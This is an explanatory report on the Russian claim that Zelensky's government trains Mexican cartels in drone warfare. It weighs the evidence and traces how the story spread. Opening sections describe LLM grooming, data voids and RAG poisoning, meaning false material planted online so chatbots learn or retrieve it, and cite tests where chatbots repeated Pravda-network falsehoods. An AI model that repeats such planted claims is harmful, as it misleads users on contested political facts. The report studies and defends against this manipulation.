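# The claim that Zelensky trains Mexican drug cartels, and its path into AI chatbots' answers

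## The claim, Gurov's report and how chatbots get their facts

The cartel story is the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, or his government trains Mexican drug cartels. It circulates in several versions. In November 2026 the newspaper Delo described a report by Pavel Gurov on Kremlin propaganda in leading AI models. One of Gurov's cases is the story that Zelensky trains the cartels on the US border, which spread with help from an American journalist. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, published its own version on 20 October 2026. As the Russian state newspaper Российская газета reported it in *Гвоздь в крышку гроба Зеленского* (2026), the training takes place in Ukraine and concerns drones. In Mexico, *Rusia acusa a gobierno de Zelenski de capacitar narcos mexicanos* (Alvarado Martínez, 2026) presented it as a Russian accusation the same day.

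Searches in Slovenian, English and Ukrainian found neither Delo's article nor Gurov's report, so this section cannot describe Gurov's affiliation or methods, the chatbots tested or their answers. It is also unclear whether Gurov meant the SVR's version of the story or another. However, several groups have run tests on the same general problem, and their work largely explains how a story like this one can end up in a chatbot's answer.

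### Training and retrieval

A chatbot that repeats the cartel story usually either learned it in training or found it on the web seconds before answering.

A language model, the program underneath a chatbot, is first trained. It starts out as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that have no useful values yet. Software feeds the model a passage from its training data, has it predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the word that follows. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word a little more probable next time. After repeating this over trillions of words, the model can answer many questions without looking anything up. When asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Canberra, because the training data contained that fact in thousands of places and the weights now make "Canberra" the likely continuation.

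The weights don't record which pages a fact came from. A model can therefore learn a false statement that occurs often enough in the training data in the same way it learns a true one, and when it repeats the statement from training, it can't reliably name the source. The training data also contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the weights don't help with later events.

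Retrieval fills that gap. When a user asks what time a pharmacy closes, the chatbot writes a search query, sends it to a search engine and gets back a list of pages. Software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model's weights do not change. If the pharmacy's website has the wrong closing time, the answer will probably have it too, and once the owner corrects the page, the next person to ask should get the right time.

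For a false story, training and retrieval differ mainly in how quickly the story can reach a chatbot's answers and how many copies of it are needed. To get in through training, the story has to be online before the cutoff, pass whatever filtering the developer applies, and appear often enough for the model to learn it. It can then stay in the weights until the developer trains the model again. With retrieval, a page published this morning can shape an answer this afternoon, and a single page may be enough if the search engine ranks it high. The page stops affecting answers once the search engine or the chatbot's developer excludes the site.

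It is often hard to tell from an answer alone where a claim came from. A link to a page that makes the claim is good evidence of retrieval, but a missing link proves little, since not every chatbot displays everything it has searched. What a model learned in training also affects how it treats the pages it retrieves, such as whether it warns the user that a site is a propaganda outlet. A chatbot can also give a false answer without drawing on any source, because a user who asks why Zelensky trains drug cartels has already supplied the claim, and the model may accept the premise.

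Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between a model's weights, its input and the web pages it searches. Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*, an article for the website Riddle, describes models that update perpetually and keep learning from earlier exchanges in a session. This is imprecise, because earlier messages stay in the model's input and influence later answers in the same conversation, but they do not change its weights. The web that the chatbot searches does change from day to day.

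### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

LLM grooming means publishing material online so that large language models (LLMs) learn it in training or retrieve it later. Re: Russia, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, distinguishes it from "scaling lies", the use of AI to mass-produce propaganda. OpenAI has acted directly against the scaling of lies by blocking accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* ("Study", 2026), a Ukrainian news item. Propagandists can groom LLMs without using AI themselves, by copying and pasting text.

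According to Andreyeva, Russia in particular goes to this trouble because it has no other way to influence chatbots' answers. A state with a leading chatbot on its own territory can influence its answers directly. Andreyeva points to DeepSeek, the Chinese model, which follows Beijing's line on sensitive topics and refuses to discuss Tiananmen in 1989. Russia has no model that competes worldwide, so it can influence the Western ones only through the text they take in.

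The usual example of grooming is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages. Viginum, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, exposed 193 of these sites in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Andreyeva identifies their operator as TigerWeb, a firm in Crimea whose head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, used to work for the company that maintains the regional government's websites. A year after Viginum, the American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published roughly three million articles a year. Almost none of them are original. *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved*, by the Ukrainian policy organisation CEDEM, describes how the network takes a text from a Russian or pro-Russian outlet, translates it with software and publishes the translation across hundreds of sites.

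The sites have almost no genuine traffic and almost no social media following, which is the main reason for thinking that they exist to feed AI systems. The inference is reasonable, but the lack of readers has other possible explanations. A contractor paid by the article, for example, would also produce millions of texts that nobody opens. Two further findings lend the grooming theory some weight. The operators tune their pages heavily for search engines, and Viginum documented the systematic insertion of links to the sites into Wikipedia articles, which makes a site look more authoritative to crawlers (the programs that collect web pages for search engines and for training data). Both practices would also help attract human readers, so the sites' purpose remains somewhat uncertain.

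CEDEM goes further, and writes that AI models encounter millions of copies of the same lie and come to treat it as reality because it appears so often. The network's output is too small to support that figure for any single story. It publishes three million articles a year, or about 8,000 a day, on all subjects and in all languages. An article that ran once on each of the 193 sites Viginum identified would exist in 193 copies. Other outlets and social media channels may add to that, but hundreds or thousands of copies seems more realistic for an ordinary falsehood. That is very little in a training set of trillions of words, but it is plenty for a search engine that has nothing else to show on the subject.

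### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), describes data voids as blind spots that adversaries can exploit and also create. Creating one is not difficult, since it only takes a made-up story that nobody else has written about. A chatbot that then searches for the topic may find only material from the people who made the story up.

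Data voids can be very small, so they can exist even within heavily covered subjects such as Zelensky and the war in Ukraine. Andreyeva tested one. On 20 November 2025 Kherson News Feed, a site in the Pravda network, published the claim that Ukrainian anti-corruption officers had found jewels from the Louvre robbery at the home of Timur Mindich, a friend of Zelensky's. The search was real and the press covered it widely, but no official statement or reputable outlet mentioned the jewels.

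Andreyeva asked the free versions of four chatbots, in Russian, whether the story was true. Perplexity confirmed it, citing the Russian outlets Ridus and Tsargrad along with sites from the Pravda network. ChatGPT answered that such reports existed, that nobody had definitively confirmed them and that the investigation was continuing. This cautious wording still leaves the reader with the impression that someone is investigating the jewels. ChatGPT also linked to articles from Euronews, Wikipedia and the Russian outlet RBC about the Louvre theft, none of which mentions Mindich. Grok cast doubt on the story, noting that it came mostly from pro-Russian or dubious sources. Gemini called it unverified and most likely part of an information-warfare operation.

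The story was almost certainly too new to be in any model's training data, so Perplexity and ChatGPT must have retrieved the details from the web, as their links also indicate. A week later, Perplexity instead answered that reliable sources did not confirm the story. Its search may have found better pages by then, or the change may have been chance, since a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next and Andreyeva's test was small.

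The void could form because reliable outlets had covered related topics but not the claim itself. They had no reason to report that officers had found no jewels. Most newly invented claims start out this way and stay so until someone rebuts them.

Larger tests suggest that voids matter beyond this case, although their main figures differ widely. NewsGuard, an American company that monitors disinformation, tested ten chatbots on falsehoods from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 34 per cent of cases, debunked it in 48 per cent and refused to answer in 18 per cent. Andreyeva dates this audit to March 2024, but InternetUA dates NewsGuard's report on the network to the start of 2025. In autumn 2025, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They found overt propaganda in only 5 per cent of answers and links to Kremlin-aligned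 sources in 8 per cent.

Andreyeva attributes the gap to method. The European researchers published a detailed description of theirs and submitted every prompt to each model four times, on different computers in two cities, whereas NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its approach. Disclosure makes the European figure easier to trust, but repeating a prompt only makes a percentage more stable and would not by itself lower it from 34 to 5. The choice of questions probably explains more of the gap. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that the network was already spreading, and the Manchester and Bern team found that the chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini and similarly found that the topic of the prompt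 made a large difference and its language only a marginal one.

GDI tested the extreme case by asking only about topics on which it had shown that a void existed. It questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large and counted 128 answers from each. In about seven in ten of each model's answers, it found contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that side with it. This rate applies to topics on which the web offers almost nothing reliable, not to questions about Ukraine in general. It is also higher because GDI counts contested claims together with false ones. GDI does not object to a chatbot citing a hostile site if the answer makes the source clear and adds the necessary context, but it found that the context was often missing.

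GDI proposes an up-to-date exclusion list of sites that belong to known malicious state actors. The list would affect what a chatbot retrieves, but not what its model had already learned in training. It would also have to deal with what Demos, a British think tank, calls RAG poisoning, which means placing false material on trustworthy-looking sites so that chatbots searching the web treat them as reliable. InternetUA reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to see how they handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials mined cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation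 as its source. An exclusion list could have caught that case because the foundation is under European Union sanctions, but it would miss a new site with a respectable name until somebody traced it.

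## What is documented about cartels and drone training in Ukraine

The cartel story has some basis in fact. Officials in the United States, Mexico and Ukraine have taken seriously the possibility that Latin American criminals join the Ukrainian forces to learn to fly attack drones, and several say it happens. They say the criminals deceive Ukraine, whereas the SVR says Zelensky's government cooperates with the criminals and officials close to him take the money.

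### The Washington Post report

On 23 September 2026 The Washington Post published an article by Alex Horton, Samantha Schmidt and Warren P. Strobel on the spread of drones among Latin American cartels. According to a summary in Mexico's Cuarto Poder, *Advierten avance de cárteles en manejo de drones*, the reporters drew on an internal US government assessment and interviews with five American officials and one Mexican official. The officials said that Mexican cartels were increasingly using money and coercion to recruit people returning from Ukraine, mainly Colombians, and had also tried to send their own affiliates there. One official expected the cartels to start using skills from military service in Ukraine within months.

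Unlike an affiliate sent by a cartel, a Colombian who goes to war for his own reasons and takes a cartel's offer after coming home was not a cartel member when a Ukrainian instructor taught him, so no background check could have caught him. Summaries of the Post's article differ on whether cartels have sent affiliates or only tried to. Cuarto Poder reports attempts, whereas El Punto Crítico's *Despliegan grupos criminales mayor tecnología aérea* (2026) cites an American official as stating that the groups do send people. Radio Santa Fe's *Carteles del narcotráfico mexicanos reclutan colombianos y los envían a Ucrania* (2026) adds, from one of the Post's sources, that these people fight under one-year contracts and that the cartels sometimes threaten their families to make sure they return. Its headline merges the hiring of returned fighters and the sending of affiliates into a single scheme,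 in which Mexican cartels recruit Colombians and send them to Ukraine to prepare for a fight with the United States.

Colombians are prominent here for reasons that have little to do with Ukraine. Decades of armed conflict have left Colombia with many experienced former soldiers, and EDMO's *Mass deaths and organs of foreign soldiers*, an article on Russian disinformation about foreign volunteers, mentions Colombians who fought in Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen. Hundreds of Colombian veterans also went to Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexican cartels are now recruiting Colombian mercenaries* (2025). The same article reports that eleven Colombians were arrested in the Mexican state of Michoacán after a roadside bomb killed eight National Guard members. Colombia's foreign ministry said all eleven were former soldiers, and President Gustavo Petro said a cartel had hired them. So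 the cartels were already buying Colombian military experience, and drone experience from Ukraine is a newer and probably more valuable kind.

The Post's article is the best evidence that the problem exists, but its main sources are unnamed and outsiders can't check the government assessment. Officials who fight the cartels also have some reason to stress how well equipped their opponents are; one complained to the Post that the traffickers have much more money than his side. Even Bensman (2026), whose opinion piece *The cartels are learning drone warfare from Ukraine* presses the issue hard, conceded on 5 September that nobody had yet publicly verified claims of a continuing problem.

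According to El Punto Crítico, the US State Department said it works with American and Ukrainian authorities to reduce the transfer of combat skills. This suggests that the department considers the problem real and sees the Ukrainian authorities as partners in addressing it.

### Investigations in Ukraine and Mexico

Ukraine was investigating such cases a year before the Post's article. The French outlet Intelligence Online first reported this on 29 July 2025, and other publications repeated it within a day. According to Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025), Mexico's National Intelligence Center had warned Ukraine early that summer that some Mexican volunteers had joined Ukraine's foreign units specifically to learn to fly FPV drones. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, often straight into the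 target. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, opened a joint investigation with military intelligence (HUR) and later extended it to Colombians.

The investigation focused on Spanish-speaking units of the International Legion, which Ukraine created for foreign fighters at the start of the full-scale war. In one case, in March 2024, a Mexican using the alias "Águila-7" registered with fraudulent Salvadoran papers, posing as a humanitarian volunteer. He then completed a full drone course in Lviv. His instructors became suspicious because he already knew too much, including how to counter electronic warfare and avoid thermal detection. Investigators later found that he probably had connections to GAFE, an elite Mexican army unit, some of whose former members have worked for cartels, notably the Zetas.

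This is weak evidence that Águila-7 was a cartel member. His connection to GAFE is only probable, and a man can serve in GAFE without working for a trafficker. His false papers show that he was hiding his identity, but not why. RBC-Ukraine's *Mexican volunteers train with Ukrainian military to operate drones for drug cartels* (2025) puts his case under the subheading "Undercover Mexican agent", but gives no reason to think that he worked for Mexico. The investigators also identified at least three former fighters of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla organisation, who had passed through the Legion on forged Panamanian or Venezuelan documents. Groups linked to the cartels had reportedly organised their journey. If so, their case is stronger evidence of cartel involvement than Águila-7's, although they came from the FARC and not from a Mexican cartel.

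The investigators compared the names of several Spanish-speaking volunteers with files at Interpol and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), according to an Intelligence Online report cited in *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills* (Altman, 2025). Some of the volunteers were suspected of having a criminal record or of having belonged to armed groups in the drug trade. Altman adds that his publication, The War Zone, could not independently verify any of this and had asked the SBU, HUR and Mexican intelligence for comment. The caution is appropriate because the July 2025 articles all go back to Intelligence Online, so they amount to one report.

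Still, the report includes an admission that Ukraine had no obvious motive to invent. An unnamed SBU official told Intelligence Online that the country had welcomed volunteers in good faith and now had to recognise that it had become a platform for spreading FPV tactics around the world. SOFX's *Cartel operatives infiltrate Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare* reports that Ukraine then moved to close the loopholes and that the SBU set up a specialist unit. The American officials who spoke to the Post a year later thought the problem persisted.

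In early October 2026, the Mexican government had apparently not established whether cartel members had gone to Ukraine for drone training. On 8 October, President Claudia Sheinbaum confirmed that her Security Cabinet was analysing a video to establish whether Mexican citizens appeared in the war zone and how they had got there, according to Dávila (2026), in *México investiga supuesta presencia de integrantes de cárteles en Ucrania*. Zócalo's *Gobierno federal indaga posible presencia de narcos en guerra de Ucrania* (2026) names the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels as the ones in question. Even if the people in the video are Mexican, investigators would still have to connect them to a cartel and show that they had gone to Ukraine for the training.

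### Why cartels want FPV training

Mexican cartels had armed drones well before Russia's full-scale invasion. *Illicit Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, dates one of the first documented cases to October 2017, when a traffic stop turned up a shop-bought quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) carrying a homemade bomb. The cartels later learned to drop munitions from drones. FPV drones arrived more recently. Altman describes one found largely intact around March 2025 near Ixtlán del Río, Nayarit, apparently after a failed attack by the Jalisco cartel on a faction of the Sinaloa cartel.

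FPV drones are much harder to fly than ordinary camera drones, which steady themselves and hover when the pilot lets go of the controls. An FPV drone in manual mode needs constant correction. An analyst of the cartels told Altman that flying one was closer to flying a real aircraft, and that hitting something with it in combat was harder still. Ukraine runs intensive courses in these skills, in which pilots practise chasing vehicles and flying through windows. Its training also covers building drones, resisting electronic warfare and coordinating with other units in battle, according to Defense News.

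A cartel does not need all of these skills to kill someone. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* says that precise targeting is difficult for criminal groups but unnecessary, because they can crash a cheap drone full of explosives into a car or a rival's drug laboratory. A drone that does not return to its pilot also leaves investigators less to trace. The skills from Ukraine become more useful when the target has defences. An article in War on the Rocks describes cartel vehicles with metal cages against drones and, in some cases, their own jammers, and foot soldiers who carry jamming equipment. Someone who has flown drones against Russian jamming has experience with such defences, and the officials cited by the Post said that the cartels were studying how to switch radio frequencies to get past jammers.

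Cartels can also learn from the war without sending members to Ukraine. Brookings notes that they have picked up ideas by watching it from a distance, and an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal lists media reports, social platforms, mercenary networks and returning fighters as ways this knowledge spreads. The equipment is also easy to get. Another article in Small Wars Journal identifies the FPV drone in what may have been the first cartel attack of its kind as a consumer model that sells for about $600. A cartel's use of a tactic from the Ukrainian front therefore does not by itself show that any of its members has been there.

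### Which parts of the story hold up

The cartel story combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. A claim for which nobody has offered evidence is also different from one that has been refuted. If the SVR had named a bank account, for example, bank records showing that no such account existed would refute the claim about it. The SVR has named no account, so there is nothing to check, and the claim remains unsupported but not disproved.

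| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel members served in Ukraine's forces and learned to fly drones | US officials in the Post; the investigation of 2025 | The published cases rest largely on suspicion | Probable; numbers unknown |
| The Ukrainian state knew | Mexico's warning in 2025; the SBU's own investigation | None | Documented for suspected cases from mid-2025 |
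| The Ukrainian state arranged it | The SVR's word | Forged papers, the SBU's investigation, cooperation with the State Department | No evidence offered; the known facts point the other way |
| Money went to officials close to Zelensky | The SVR's word | Nothing specific enough to test | No evidence offered |
| US agencies are investigating Kyiv's dealings with the cartels | The SVR's word | The State Department treats Ukraine as a partner on the problem | No evidence offered |
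| The training takes place on the US border | None | The documented training took place in Ukraine, where the SVR also puts it | No evidence offered; conflicts with the other accounts |

The main dispute over the first claim is about scale. The SVR says that at least 80 people have trained in the Ukrainian army, and Alvarado Martínez repeated the figure in a subheading that describes them as members of Mexican organised crime. The 2025 investigation turned up one Mexican with a detailed story, three former guerrillas and an unstated number of names under review. The SVR's figure is not absurd, given that hundreds of Colombians alone have fought in Ukraine, but the agency has not said who the 80 people are or how they were identified.

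The second and third claims are easy to confuse because "Ukraine trained cartel members" can describe either. Ukraine probably did train some, since its instructors taught whoever the Legion had accepted. But if the government had been working with the cartels, their men would not have needed forged Salvadoran papers. The evidence does leave open whether Ukraine was negligent. That is a fair question, but negligence is a much weaker criticism than an arrangement between Zelensky and the cartels. Ukraine badly needed foreign soldiers and may have checked them too lightly. HUR also had a reason to play down any failure of its own, because it ran the Legion units in question and was one of the two services investigating them.

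The claim about money also fits poorly with what the officials describe. According to RT, the Russian state outlet, the SVR alleges that the cartels paid for the training with money from drug sales in the United States. In the Post's account, the cartels spend their money on the returning fighters. A man who enlists under contract gets the drone course as part of his service, so it is unclear what a cartel would buy from the president's circle. It could conceivably be protection from background checks, but the SVR does not say so.

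The claim of an American investigation rests on hearsay. Sputnik's *US Probing Ukraine's Narco Links to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) has a headline about a US probe, but its summary is only that, according to the SVR, Zelensky's office has learned that American law enforcement has obtained information. The SVR, a Russian intelligence service, is the only source for this. American agencies do study the cartels' drones, and the SBU's investigators had names compared with DEA files, but both facts concern the cartels and individual volunteers and do not imply an investigation of Kyiv.

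The SVR's record on the subject is also a reason for doubt. In the third year of the war, it said that American private military companies were recruiting Mexican and Colombian cartel members from US prisons to fight for Ukraine, under the guidance of the DEA and the FBI. The American broadcaster VOA rated that claim unsubstantiated. In June 2026, according to Europa Press' *Rusia acusa a Ucrania de "aumentar su cooperación" con cárteles de México* (2026), the SVR alleged that Ukraine worked with Mexican cartels on drug trafficking in Europe and hoped for their help in recruiting mercenaries. These versions do not strictly contradict one another, but in the SVR's account American agencies went from organising the recruitment of cartel members for Ukraine to uncovering Ukraine's cooperation with the cartels, and the SVR did not explain the change.

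The border, the strangest element of the story, appears in Gurov's version. Drones are a real problem there, but none of the reports cited here involves Ukrainian instructors. Mexico News Daily's *US official claims cartels are conducting thousands of drone ops* covers cartel flights at the border. In September 2025, JCAT's *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by FTO-Designated Mexico-Based Cartels* (2025), a notice from a US counterterrorism team, warned of the danger to American security officials. But Mexico's security ministry rejected talk of a "drone war" in August 2026, according to Wachauf (2026) in *Seguridad descarta aseguramiento de drones en la frontera con EU*.

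The border version of the claim may come from a careless summary of the SVR's statement, which mentioned the border as the place where cartel pilots trained in Ukraine could endanger American officers. A summary could easily misreport it as the place of training too. The claim could also have come from reports about returned veterans. RT, citing the Post, describes them as instructors for the cartels, and instructors in Mexico could in principle work anywhere in the country, including the north. Even then, the cartels would have hired them, not Zelensky. The United States runs a documented programme of drone training in Mexico. Mexico News Daily reports that an American official, Michael Torphy, said the United States was sending people to teach Mexico how to counter drones.

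Ukrainian officials and fact-checkers have answered some related stories. In UNITED24 Media's *Spy games in the Alps*, HUR says an allegation that one of its officers trafficked drugs is part of a Russian information operation. Ukrinform's *Russian fake from the Netherlands* traces a claim that the SBU had ties to a drug syndicate to an anonymous figure who cited a deleted post on a conspiracy site. Neither article addresses the SVR's claims about drone training, payments and an American investigation. Readers will have trouble finding a direct rebuttal of those claims, but can easily find the reports about infiltrators, which support the first part of the story.

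## How the story spread from Russian outlets to American readers

Intelligence Online reported in July 2025 that cartel members were learning to fly drones in Ukraine, and The Washington Post reported it in September 2026. The SVR took up the story on 20 October 2026, adding claims about the number of trainees, payments to officials and information held by American investigators. Part of the story therefore came from Western outlets, and Russian outlets then spread a more damaging version in the West.

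### American versions in 2025

In February 2025 former Fox News host Tucker Carlson claimed, in a conversation with retired lieutenant colonel Daniel L. Davis, that Ukraine was reselling half of its American weapons to Mexican cartels operating at the US border. *Tucker Carlson spreads fake that Kyiv sells U.S. weapons to Mexico* (Mostavlyuk, 2025) reports that he also alleged that US intelligence knew about the sales and profited from them. He offered no proof and, according to factchecker.gr's *CLAIM* (2025), admitted having none.

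Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, rejected the claim within days. The Greek fact-checkers also rated it false and traced the wider story of Ukrainian arms sales to misleading news reports, mistranslations and videos taken out of context.

Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, a Romanian fact-check, treats Carlson's version as the best-known form of a rumour that had already circulated for more than three years. In other versions, the Ukrainian army has armed Hamas, Swedish and Dutch gangsters, French protesters and Nigerian insurgents. Veridica also cites a September 2022 BBC investigation that uncovered a network of people, most likely Russian citizens, posing as Ukrainian arms dealers on the dark web. After Carlson repeated the rumour, Moscow's official press presented it as having originated in the West. Carlson may not have known this would happen, and these accounts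 give no reason to think he worked with Russia.

Carlson's claim was about weapons. The American website ZeroHedge addressed training in *Is Ukraine Training Drug Cartel Mercenaries From Latin America*. The article mentions that Intelligence Online's report came out "in July" but gives no year, so the article probably dates from the second half of 2025, about a year before the SVR's October statement.

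ZeroHedge's evidence is thin. It cites a Colombian who told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that he had heard from home about cartels in Colombia learning from the war and attacking soldiers and police with FPV drones. This is hearsay, and it suggests that cartels copied a tactic, not that they sent people to Ukraine. ZeroHedge also cites Intelligence Online's report secondhand, through The Insider, which ZeroHedge calls a Russian website. The Insider is an independent outlet that the Russian authorities have banned, so citing it is not a sign of Kremlin influence.

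The article acknowledges that others regard talk of direct recruitment from the cartels as disinformation, apart from isolated cases. But someone who sees only the headline will think Ukraine might be training the cartels. A copy of the article also appeared on MirTesen, a Russian blogging platform.

### The SVR's statement of June 2026

In April 2024 the SVR accused American agencies of recruiting cartel members to fight in Ukraine. VOA's *Russia’s spy agency baselessly claims DEA and FBI enlist Mexican, Colombian drug cartels* rejected the claim. On 29 June 2026 the SVR instead accused Ukraine's security services of deliberately tolerating a growing flow of drugs from Latin America to Europe, Российская газета reported. The SVR said the drugs passed through ports in the Odesa region and then through Poland, Moldova and Romania. It claimed that Zelensky's government wanted the income because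 the West could not satisfy all its requests, and that the cartels in turn helped Kyiv find mercenaries. Sputnik's *Ukraine Stepping Up Cooperation With Mexico's Leading Drug Cartels* (2026) adds that the cartels wanted access to Ukraine's black market for weapons, a claim that resembles the rumour Carlson had repeated. Neither the Российская газета article nor the Sputnik one mentions drone training.

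Russian media carried the statement almost at once. RT published it at 11:38 Moscow time and Российская газета at 11:40. Bloknot, a Russian news site, followed at 12:27, so the story cannot have begun there. The state outlets' headlines were about Ukraine or Kyiv, but Bloknot wrote in *Деньги, наркотики и оружие* ("Money, drugs and weapons", 2026) that Zelensky himself had "made friends" with the cartels. Bloknot also filled the page's title with phrases people might search for, including the Russian for "Zelensky latest news" and "Zelensky drug addict".

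The weekly Аргументы и факты took up the friendship theme in the early hours of 30 June. In *Особый груз* ("Special cargo", 2026), the political scientist Vasily Vakarov said that Kyiv's relations with the cartels had become closer under Zelensky and that the president had a personal interest. Within fifteen hours of RT's first report, coverage had shifted from an accusation about smuggling routes to Zelensky's own motives, partly on the basis of a commentator's opinion.

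### Training enters the Russian coverage

The Post published its report on returning fighters and cartel recruitment on 23 September. Four days later the Russian newspaper Izvestia ran an opinion piece by the military commentator Boris Dzherelievsky, *Украинское эхо* ("Ukrainian echo", 2026). He wrote that Ukraine's armed forces prepare "valuable personnel" for drug cartels. The timing suggests he was responding to the Post, though he could equally have drawn on the reports of July 2025.

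His wording shifts responsibility to the Ukrainian army. The Post describes cartels recruiting people who already have Ukrainian training, or trying to get their own people into the army. An army that prepares personnel *for* cartels sounds like a willing supplier. Izvestia is also not wholly independent on the war, since it acknowledges on its website that it receives financial support from Russia's digital development ministry.

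By mid-October, American officials had confirmed a real problem, a Russian newspaper had recast it as a service that Ukraine's army provided, and the SVR itself had accused Kyiv of working with the cartels. Mexico's government was also looking into the matter. The SVR has not said where its information came from. The simplest explanation is that it combined these elements, but it may also have had its own sources.

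### The SVR's statement of 20 October

Sputnik quotes the opening of the SVR's statement, which describes "a new wave of panic" in Kyiv over what the Americans had supposedly learned while investigating the cartels.

According to the statement as Российская газета gives it, the cartels had long sent fighters to Ukraine to learn to assemble drones and use them in combat. The statement is the source of the figure of 80 trainees and of the claim that drug money went to officials close to Zelensky. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva adds, in *СВР сообщила о связях офиса Зеленского с наркокартелями Мексики* (2026), that people in Kyiv understood the danger that drone operators trained in Ukraine posed to American officers. The SVR predicted that the affair could help end Zelensky's career.

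In June, the SVR alleged that the cartels supplied Ukraine with soldiers and that Ukraine gave them a route for their drugs. In October, it alleged that Ukraine supplied the cartels with drone pilots and that officials took cash. Both allegations could be true, but a reader who remembers only that the SVR has repeatedly linked Zelensky to cartels may think the two statements confirm each other, even though they come from the same agency and describe different activities.

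The SVR also said the Americans had discovered the scheme, which makes the accusation more persuasive to an American audience than a Russian discovery would. The claim is also hard to disprove, because American police rarely comment on what they learn during an investigation. Even a denial from Washington would leave open whether Zelensky's office had heard something and panicked.

### How outlets carried it

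RT, Govorit Moskva, Sputnik and Rossiyskaya Gazeta published the statement within 44 minutes. Sputnik published its English version seven minutes after RT's first article in Russian. Government press offices send statements to many newsrooms at once, and news sites in any country can publish an official announcement within minutes, so this speed does not require secret coordination.

Sputnik's Portuguese-language service followed with *EUA investigam ligações da Ucrânia com cartéis de drogas mexicanos* (2026). Citing the SVR, the article told readers in Brazil that the United States had received information about the cooperation and that this threatened Zelensky's career.

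Later articles increasingly treated the cooperation as established. In Sputnik's *SVR Report on Ukraine’s Mexican Drug Gang Links Could Pressure Zelensky* (2026), Alexander Stepanov of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Latin America called the SVR's allegations "these facts" and thought they could be used to pressure Kyiv. He also said that the US government would never publicly acknowledge having used drug cartels for its own interests. This new accusation fits poorly with the SVR's, because if Washington was using the cartels, it is less clear why Kyiv would panic when Washington discovered the cooperation.

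Russian outlets also exaggerated the American investigation. The SVR said the Americans were investigating the cartels and came across information about Kyiv. Sputnik made Ukraine the target, with a headline that described the United States as "probing Ukraine's narco links". That evening Izvestia published *Словить расследование* ("Catching an investigation", 2026), with a summary that stated as fact that an investigation into Ukraine's links with the cartels had begun in the United States. Neither Sputnik's headline nor Izvestia's summary mentioned the SVR.

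The next morning, Vesti, the news service of Russian state television, added a politician's comments to the story. Alexander Voloshin, who represents the Russian-controlled part of Ukraine's Donetsk region in Russia's upper house, told the news agency TASS that American law enforcement had repeatedly drawn attention to cartels sending fighters to Ukraine. The day before, the SVR had said only that the Americans had obtained information. Voloshin may have been thinking of the officials in the Post's report, who did describe cartels trying to send fighters. But those officials did not accuse Zelensky's government of cooperating, and readers of the Vesti article have no way to tell their account from the SVR's accusation.

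RT's long evening article, *«Гвоздь в крышку гроба»* ("Nail in the coffin", 2026), presented the SVR's claims alongside earlier press reports that foreign criminals had gained combat experience in Ukraine. Experts told RT that Ukraine had become a hub for arming criminals and spreading know-how among them. The press reports support the idea that criminals have learned from the war, but not the claim about payments to officials. A reader who finds that one of the reports is genuine may trust the rest of the article too.

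The timetable below uses Moscow time, so two of the articles from the Americas fall on 21 October although their publishers dated them 20 October.

| Moscow time | Outlet | Claim in the headline or summary | Source named there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 11:12 | RT | Cartel ties could end Zelensky's career | SVR |
| 11:18 | Govorit Moskva | Zelensky's office has ties to cartels | SVR |
| 11:19 | Sputnik | The US is probing Ukraine's links to cartels | SVR |
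| 11:56 | Российская газета | The US is investigating Ukraine's links to cartels | SVR |
| 15:27 | Sputnik Brasil | The US is investigating Ukraine's links to cartels | SVR |
| 16:01 | Sputnik | The report could put pressure on Zelensky | SVR, Stepanov |
| 18:30 | Izvestia | A US investigation has begun; at least 80 fighters trained | None |
| 21:12 | Calibre800 | The US is investigating; cartels pay officials near Zelensky | Russian intelligence |
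| 22:37 | RT | Cooperation with cartels could have consequences for Kyiv | SVR, press reports, experts |
| 21 October, 01:45 | Cuba Headlines | Zelensky's "regime" works with cartels and defies US warnings | SVR |
| 03:48 | ejecentral | Zelensky trains drug traffickers to use drones | Russian government |
| 04:39 | Vesti | Kyiv's cooperation with cartels threatens the US | Voloshin |

The three outlets in the table based outside Russia made clear where the accusation came from. Calibre800's *EU investiga la relacion de los carteles mexicanos con el gobierno de Zelenski* (2026) attributes the claim to Russian intelligence at the end of its headline. ("EU" here is a Spanish abbreviation for the United States.) Calibre800 is the website of a Spanish-language radio programme and has a section for news from El Paso, Texas, so the claim may have reached some Americans on the border.

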